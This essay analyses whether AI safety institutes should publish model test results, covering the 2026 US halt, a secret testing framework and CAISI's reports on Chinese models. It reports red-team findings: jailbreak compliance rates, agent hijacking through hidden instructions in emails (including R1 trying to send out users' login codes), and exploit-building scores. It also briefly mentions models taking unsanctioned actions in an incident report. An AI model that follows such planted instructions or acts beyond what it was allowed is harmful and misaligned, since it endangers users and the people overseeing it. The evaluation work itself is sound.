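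They can also point out that lay readers misread test results. For instance, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack, which does not mean that it has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a real company. Even within the simulation, ten attempts are so few that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack once in ten attempts, which is not enough to show that it is weaker at it. UK AISI itself warned that low scores could lead policymakers to underestimate a model if testers gave it too little computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

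These are good reasons to publish results with an explanation, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview. Some of its caveats reached a lay audience. Bailey told the Treasury Committee about the limits of simulated tests, and eWeek told its readers that UK AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their filters. Too little information also causes mistakes. Before Maynard cited UK AISI's results in July, he had told the minister that the institute was not testing any of the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, which would prevent much of the misreading.

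The case for relying on private briefings is reasonably strong for ministers and security agencies, and for operators who need only simple advice, but much weaker for people who have to compare products or hold the government to account. Members of the House of Lords could have learned in a confidential briefing that UK AISI had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards, but they could not then have asked in public why Anthropic released the model anyway.

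## What does publication put at risk, and why did the United States stop it in 2026?

Publication can help attackers, make developers less willing to share their models, spoil test questions, mislead readers, and cost a company sales over an early result that proves wrong. Most of these risks justify waiting for a fix or leaving out some details, but few justify withholding a finding permanently. When the US government told CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, press reports linked the decision to national security. National security is a different justification from private remediation because it can be used to keep a finding secret long after the developer has fixed what it can.

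### Help for attackers

The case for delaying publication is clearest for a working jailbreak. Its exact wording may also work on another company's model, so a tester might reasonably never publish it. But an attacker gains very little from learning that the jailbreak existed, how long it took to find, or whether the developer fixed it.

A rule of silence until a fix is harder to apply to open-weight models, because no fix reaches the copies already in use. A tester who followed it would have to stay silent for as long as anyone used those copies. The tester should still keep the technique private but publish a warning, since only the people running the copies can add protections or switch to another model.

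Publishing a capability finding rarely shows anyone how to carry out an attack. It may tell criminals which model to choose, but if the model is public, they can learn that by trying it. The risk is greater when only a few approved organisations can use the model, because a high score might make the model worth stealing. Developers often advertise such abilities anyway. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity when only vetted American organisations could use it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

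Some findings stay dangerous to publish even after the developer retrains the model. If a model solves a difficult step in making a biological weapon during a test, the record of the test contains the solution. This is the best argument for withholding findings permanently, and it may be why UK AISI left its biology results out of the joint reports of 2024. But the argument covers only the solution itself, so an institute could still disclose that it ran the test and roughly how the model compared with earlier ones.

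Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Anyone who stole an institute's private reports would get working attacks that a careful public summary would leave out.

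### Spoiled tests and early results

Developers might train on published test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret while the test is in use, but publishing the scores doesn't carry that risk.

A chemistry test released in late October 2026 shows how results can be published without the questions behind them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale AI developed with the renamed American centre. Scale tested roughly 30 models and reported that accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, with the best models at about 67 per cent. It also found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale kept the questions private so that future models would not have seen them.

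The risk that lay readers will misread a test result is a weaker reason to withhold it. They will understand the test no better after the developer has fixed a flaw, so if this risk justified withholding the result, it would justify withholding it permanently. The same reasoning would count against publishing developers' own system cards. The better remedy is to explain the result, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview.

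An early result can harm a company unfairly, especially if it rests on only a few attempts. If two models each have a 20 per cent chance of completing a simulated attack and a tester tries each ten times, there is about a 39 per cent chance that their scores will differ by two or more successes. A newspaper could then report that one model was much more dangerous than the other, although they were equally capable. With a hundred attempts each, a gap of 20 percentage points or more would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

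So a tester has good reason to finish its work and let the developer check the facts before publishing. Once the result is sound, lost sales are no longer a good reason to withhold it, because buyers who avoid a less safe product are using the information as they should. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a mistaken finding could have cost it a great deal, and investors had an unusually strong interest in an accurate one.

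### Would developers stop cooperating?

The fear of losing access could justify withholding more findings than any other argument for silence. A company may dislike an unfavourable finding just as much after it has fixed the flaw, so an institute that wanted to keep every developer happy might never publish one. If this were the real reason for silence, developers' objections would determine what the public learned, regardless of the danger to anyone else.

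Companies have legitimate worries about government testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises developers to weigh the effects on their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part. But these worries mostly concern trade secrets, and an institute can publish a score without describing how the model works.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that publication does not always damage the relationship. The two institutes published a full report on its o1 model in 2024, yet in June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. It had also discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, while CAISI was still free to publish. Their decision is weaker evidence, because the centre's only reports on American models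 were by then more than a year old and the companies may not have expected another.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models had crossed it, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role in this part of the order, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

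The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development was covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help select those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the partners would get the model before the public, the government might see it considerably earlier than 30 days before public release, which is how press accounts often describe the arrangement. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a previous draft reportedly proposed 90 days.

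The order also created a clearinghouse, later called GOLD EAGLE, to find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to fix such weaknesses "at scale". The clearinghouse's work resembles private remediation, except that the flaws are in software an AI model might attack and not necessarily in the model itself.

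The order did not require CAISI to stop publishing. It called for "nondisclosure requirements" on access to covered models, but it also directed agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about testing. The government therefore published CAISI's work by choice and could stop without breaching those agreements.

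### The June instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, one week after Trump signed the order. Its article, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, though it could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

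The Journal linked the halt to growing concern about national security. Gizmodo, summarising the Journal's report, wrote that officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. Neither account quotes an official explaining how a CAISI report would help an attacker, though these dangers are serious and a government might reasonably want to review what it publishes while it builds a classified testing system.

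Officials also disagreed about who should control testing. Some thought the halt showed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were upset because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and that the administration was working closely together. She said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The halt could reflect both security concerns and a wish for control, since an official who believes AI has become a security problem will naturally want security agencies to run the tests.

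White House officials had already told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Journal. NIST's text named the companies, described the purposes of testing and gave the number of completed evaluations, but contained no test results. It is hard to see how removing it protected a secret. It seems more likely that officials wanted to coordinate announcements while the White House prepared the order.

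The government soon pressed a developer much harder than CAISI could. In June, after the authorities discovered a jailbreak, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by putting export controls on them. Anthropic took the models off the market for several weeks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

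This episode supports part of the case for private remediation, because the government and the developer dealt with a safeguard problem together. It also weakens the argument that the government must keep its findings private to preserve access to models. CAISI still had no power to compel a test, but a developer that refused to cooperate because of an embarrassing report would have to consider what the rest of the administration might do.

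### A framework that only participants could read

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to Washington the next day to discuss it. The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

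Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excluded open models. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a small company might not know whether its next model would count. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

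Explaining the administration's approach at a security conference on 4 August, Cairncross said that the country needs a flexible structure in which government and industry can share information, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). He also said that industry was very sensitive to the security concerns. He makes a reasonable argument against fixing technical rules in law, but it doesn't show that the rules must be secret. Google Project Zero, for instance, regularly changes its disclosure policy and publishes each change.

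The White House also defended the secrecy, arguing that parts of the evaluation had to remain secret and that security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson also said that the administration would not necessarily share information widely just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

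Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, made a more detailed case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It argues that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. It adds that the administration had a record of using regulatory power to reward and punish companies. The order made participation voluntary, so the word "choosing" is disputed, but after the June export controls, a developer might not feel entirely free to refuse.

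### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public access to government records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks. Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew the legal protections that the government said GOLD EAGLE needed, and new models were already going through the secret review.

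The government replied on 30 October, after that date had passed. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to produce the documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examined the government's letter and index. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

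| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law, and confidential government deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Confidential government deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

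According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For the messages, the government adds that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. That is a plausible commercial reason to hide some names while the lists remain sensitive, but not to hide the rules for choosing partners.

In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Yet the national security exemption that the government invoked in October applies only to properly classified information. Either the August report was wrong or officials classified the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions were valid.

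Private remediation is a weak reason to withhold the framework, which sets out who may examine a model and on what terms, so there is no flaw for a developer to repair before publication. The government has a better reason to hide the exact thresholds, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the limit. But developers are also the most likely to see the framework, and withholding it from everyone else does not stop them from doing this.

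### Congress and the centre's new reporting line

Congress had little public information for judging these arguments. In June, Senator Budd had asked for publication to resume, and in August other members began asking why the reports had stopped. The Congressional Research Service had suggested in July that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. That choice would be easier if legislators knew how the voluntary tests were going.

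The pause continued for more than three months after the framework's deadline. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had not resumed publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was serving as the centre's acting director.

This followed a wider reorganisation in which Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton was leading the force. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his scientific advisers.

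Critics told the Associated Press that closer political control might lead officials to alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought it could bring the small centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could run better tests while the White House decided who heard about them. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But if the centre doesn't publish, outsiders have no earlier version to compare with what officials later say.

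DualChem is a partial exception to the halt in publication, because Scale released the results of a test developed with CAISSI. Its publication in October shows that the government had not blocked all of the centre's research, but the company's release did not replace the centre's own assessments of new models.

### What each defence would allow the public to know

Private remediation and national security lead to different rules about publication, even when both would keep a finding secret at first.

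| Information | If the aim is private remediation | If the aim is national security |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a jailbreak | Withhold until the fix, and longer if it works on other models | Withhold while it could help an attacker |
| The existence of a repaired flaw | Publish after the fix | Usually publish, unless it reveals a secret method |
| A cyber capability score | Publish by launch, if the developer has no repair to make | Withhold if the score reveals something an enemy could use |
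| A solution to a step in making a weapon | No reason to withhold once the developer has acted | Withhold permanently |
| The number of tests and fixes | Publish | Usually publish |

National security is the stronger defence for withholding a small group of findings. If private remediation were the only reason to withhold them, an institute could publish a weapons method once the developer had stopped the model from revealing it, which would be a mistake. But neither defence explains a general halt. The order classified only the measurement of cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI's predecessor had also published results on biology and software development. Some of those results might be too sensitive to publish, but officials could have decided that case by case.

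The halt also could not keep the general level of these models' abilities secret. UK AISI published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September, three months after CAISI stopped publishing, and OpenAI included British test results in the model's system card. Both publications covered Astra's hacking skills.

The American government could reply that publishing its own test results would reveal more. A classified test might use real weaknesses in government networks, so an enemy could learn something about those networks even from a score. NIST said in May that the testing agreements support work in classified environments. This is a good reason to protect some CAISI results, but not all. The 2024 tests used public cybersecurity challenges, and reporting that a model solved 45 per cent of them does not expose a secret network.

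If the reported wording of the instruction meant that the halt would last only while agencies implemented the order, officials did not necessarily intend to suppress every finding permanently. But they gave no public end date, so by November anyone waiting for a result could not tell whether the halt was temporary or permanent.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI continued to publish after the American halt, so if publication makes developers withdraw their models, it should have been the first to lose access. It did lose access to at least one important model in September 2026, but the available evidence suggests this happened because the American government wanted to go first, not because of anything UK AISI had published.

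Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been excluded from testing an Anthropic model before release. Some British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Minval Politika's summary adds that some suspected the US government had requested the exclusion, though nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment on the exclusion, but had said it was coordinating with the government to give more partners access at home and abroad.

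Politico reported the broader request later that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received the models. The official explained that "they're American companies" and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

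This is a coherent security argument. If a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, the United States would want to fix them before more people gain access to the model, even in an allied country. But the policy may not have been as settled as the official claimed. UK AISI had routinely tested models before release, and it tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the request became public. The two accounts could both be accurate if American agencies had already finished with Astra when the British testers received it.

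The timing does leave room to suspect that UK AISI's publications contributed to the exclusion. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions described in the institute's August incident report, and Anthropic withheld the next version a few weeks later. Such a report might well have annoyed a company. ITPro's article about the exclusion mentions UK AISI's account of the incident but does not suggest that the report led to the exclusion.

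Other facts fit the official explanation better. UK AISI director Henry de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Anthropic could have punished UK AISI without excluding every other foreign organisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared in the August incident report, yet OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra. None of the reported reasons for the White House request involves publication. Anthropic's private motives are unknown, but there is no public evidence that UK AISI lost access because of what it published.

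The dispute appears to have eased in October. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or OpenAI's newest models. He also said, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

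Testing second could still make British tests less useful, because UK AISI may have only a few days left if American agencies use most of the time between a model's completion and its launch. The two governments could avoid some of this by testing together, as they did in 2024. But greater secrecy in Britain would probably not have prevented the September request. The White House's stated objection was to foreign access before an American review, and it would apply equally to an institute that had published nothing.

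## Can silence about domestic models be squared with public criticism of foreign ones?

The two can be squared only partly. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models, two of them after the June halt, and no known report devoted to an American model. CAISI has a good reason to warn the public about open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. But that reason applies equally to American open-weight models, and CAISI has not published a report on one.

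### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI published its first report on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss).

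The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's low prices were also misleading, because customers care about the cost of finishing a task, and GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 for 35 per cent less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, its most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI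 Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the example of R1 trying to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models.

The government presented these results as a national victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted his description of the Chinese models as "adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supportive reaction that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models being "easier to subvert".

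CAISI's next report, in December 2025, was on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind leading American ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5 and 49.5 for gpt-oss. It outscored gpt-oss on two other tests of cyber and software skills, and GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. It was heavily censored in Chinese, with answers that agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points, but much less so in English, at 7 per cent. The published findings covered ability, censorship and downloads but not jailbreaks or hijacking, so they gave buyers little security advice.

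On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. To reach its estimate, CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions, using the formula

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

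This report was much more restrained than the first. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

### Criticism of method and motive

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the 2025 report industrial policy presented as neutral evaluation. He objected that outsiders could not reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI had looked for Chinese but not American bias in the models.

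The objection about bias is fair. A test that counts only Communist Party narratives will favour American models, and it doesn't measure the errors an American model makes in its own country's favour. The objection about private benchmarks is weaker, because a developer can train on public questions. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was also wide on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, where V4 Pro scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

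The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the United States and China, whereas an independent index shows a roughly constant one. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. The size of that lead also depends on which tests are averaged, since V4 Pro was close to the best American models in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity.

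Lutnick's statement leaves little doubt that the administration wanted to promote American products, which is a reason to check CAISI's numbers. UK AISI's tests provide a check for one model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that its cyber skills were level with those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. UK AISI found the same on its own short cyber tasks, though GLM-5.2 did less well on UK AISI's longer simulated attacks.

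### Two more reports after the June halt

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July 2026, more than five weeks after the press reported the halt. CAISI (2026) says it completed the work on 8 July, so it probably did much of the testing after the White House had told it to stop publishing. On 23 July, it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In practice, the halt did not cover Chinese models, at least in July.

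CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is measured. It says GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and calls its safeguards "mixed". The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are working attacks on a software weakness. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It resisted all 31 publicly available hijacking attacks. Automated attacks tailored to the model took longer to succeed than they did on other open-weight models, but less time than on closed American ones.

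In its safeguards tests, CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. This is the right comparison for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself. It may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and says could give different results.

The report also gives scores for named American models. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. CAISI had tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. It published these offensive cyber scores while it was reportedly under orders not to publish its assessments, which makes it hard to argue that such scores were too dangerous to release. The silence about American models was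 therefore incomplete, although they appeared only as a standard for judging a Chinese one.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) follows the same pattern. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models became able to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

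No CAISI evaluation of a foreign model appears to have followed by late November. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if it includes July but may accurately describe the months after. The centre did continue to publish on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft document on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do, and the centre asked for public comment on the draft on 24 November.

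### Reasons to treat foreign models differently

CAISI has no testing agreement with DeepSeek or Z.ai to put at risk. It downloaded their models and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need either company's consent, and neither could withdraw access. American developers, by contrast, give CAISI access to unreleased models and their engineers' time. That is a good reason to protect what they share in confidence, but not to stay silent about a released American model that CAISI could buy or download. CAISI has sometimes published results even when it had special access. The public cannot use Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards off, so the developers presumably helped CAISI test them that way, and CAISI published the scores.

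Another defence is that the Chinese models were already on the market, so a report could no longer disrupt a launch and other researchers could check its findings. The same is true of every American model from the day of its release, so this defence justifies delaying reports on American models by only a few weeks.

The best defence of treating the two differently is that developers cannot repair downloaded copies of a model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers permanently lose control of a model once they release its weights (the trained parameters). A private report to DeepSeek could improve its online service and its next model, but a company already running its own copy of R1 would need a public warning.

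However, this defence justifies only some of what CAISI has published. It justifies a warning about hijacking, since a business that runs a vulnerable model may become the victim. It gives a weaker reason to publish jailbreak rates because, as CAISI notes, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals anyway. It gives no reason to publish a rival's prices or download figures, which can be useful to buyers and officials but belong in an assessment of foreign competition.

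A private report also achieves little if the developer doesn't want to fix the problem. CAISI could hardly expect a letter to persuade DeepSeek to remove answers that follow the Chinese government's line. But the same argument should apply to an American company that declines to fix a flaw because the repair would delay a product.

CAISI's staff can point to their mandate, under which they are instructed to publish on Chinese models. NIST says the mandate also includes assessing the capabilities of American systems, but the instruction to publish is specific to China. The mandate explains why a centre with few staff wrote the reports it did, but it can't justify treating domestic and foreign models differently, because the administration chose that difference when it wrote the mandate.

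The administration could instead openly defend the difference as a matter of national interest. A government may reasonably want to expose a rival's weaknesses and hide its own country's. This argument is persuasive for classified findings but less so for ordinary security tests, because when CAISI publishes how DeepSeek's agents fail, it also shows DeepSeek what to improve.

### Four cases that separate the two rules

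CAISI may decide what to publish based on whether a flaw can be fixed or on the developer's nationality. If it considers whether a fix is possible, it would keep a flaw private while the developer repairs it, but publish at once if no repair can reach users. It would also publish capability scores at launch, since they require no repair. If it goes by nationality, it would publish its findings about Chinese models and withhold those about American ones. In either case, it would leave out instructions that an attacker could copy.

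| Model | Rule based on whether a fix is possible | Rule based on nationality | What CAISI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, closed (such as GPT-5.5) | Publish flaws after the repair and capability scores at launch | Publish nothing | No separate report, but scores in reports on Chinese models |
| American, open-weight (such as gpt-oss) | Publish flaws and scores as soon as the weights are out | Publish nothing | No separate report, but scores in reports on Chinese models |
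| Chinese, closed | Publish flaws after a repair or a missed deadline, and scores at launch | Publish everything at once | No clear case, but published on Kimi K3 days before its weights were due |
| Chinese, open-weight (such as GLM-5.2) | Publish flaws and scores at once | Publish everything at once | Four reports |

Under either rule, CAISI would publish reports on Chinese open-weight models. Four of its five reports therefore don't help determine which rule it follows, and the other cases are more useful for this.

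Both rules would keep a flaw in GPT-5.5 private until OpenAI had fixed it, but only the rule based on nationality would keep it private afterwards. CAISI's experts examined the model, and the public learned their conclusions from OpenAI's system card. Within weeks of the launch, CAISI published GPT-5.5's scores on several tests in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is close to what the other rule would require for capabilities. But CAISI has published nothing about GPT-5.5's flaws comparable to its findings on DeepSeek.

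The clearest test is gpt-oss. CAISI needed no agreement to examine it, OpenAI could not repair the downloaded copies, and CAISI already had results because it had used the model for comparison in 2025. Apart from nationality, every reason for publishing on Kimi K2 Thinking also applied to gpt-oss. Perhaps CAISI found nothing alarming, since gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench than any of the three DeepSeek models. But buyers can use good results too, and NIST's summary gave a single jailbreak figure for the American models, which does not show how gpt-oss compared with the closed ones.

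The administration's testing framework does not fill this gap, because it excludes open models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. An American open-weight model can therefore reach the public without a review under the framework or a public report from CAISI, even though open-weight models are the American products that a later fix helps least.

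Kimi K3 is a less clear case. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so when the two institutes published on 23 July, Moonshot could still have postponed the release or changed the model. A rule based on whether a fix is possible would have required the institutes to tell Moonshot before publishing. They may have done so, although their assessment doesn't mention it. They also had good reason to publish quickly, because a few days' notice could help defenders prepare. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway.

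A rule based on nationality therefore fits CAISI's practice better, but the evidence comes mainly from one model, gpt-oss, and from the lack of reports on repaired flaws in closed American models. This evidence doesn't prove that anyone set out to protect American companies, because a small staff told to publish on China could produce the same pattern.

### Senator Budd's case for publication

In a letter on 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's experts had earned the trust of leading American developers. He added that CAISI had publicly shown how Chinese models compared with American ones, and that its work on DeepSeek's vulnerabilities let businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese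 platforms".

The last reason also supports publishing evaluations of American models, since businesses could use them to avoid unsafe models too. Budd did not draw this conclusion. His request covered CAISI's research in general, but the only unsafe products he mentioned were Chinese. A month later, the government had in effect granted the part of his request that concerned China by publishing the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

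The harm a warning can prevent depends on how many people use a model as well as how secure it is. The 2025 results support the claim that foreign models are much less secure, but this doesn't mean that warnings about them prevent more harm, so it isn't enough to justify limiting the argument to them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 American firms use an American agent that an attack hijacks 4 per cent of the time, and 50 firms use a Chinese agent that the same attack hijacks 37 per cent of the time. If an attacker tries once against each firm, the attack will succeed against about 40 firms using the American agent and about 19 using the Chinese one.

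According to CAISI's own figures, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month as Kimi K2 Thinking had in its first month. A report on gpt-oss would therefore have concerned many more users. DeepSeek is a better choice of subject when judged by use. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through the service OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model used for comparison.

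If the American model is closed, a private report might lead its developer to cut the rate from 4 per cent to 1, which would help all 1,000 firms. But a firm still could not tell whether the developer had made the repair, or which of two American products was now safer.

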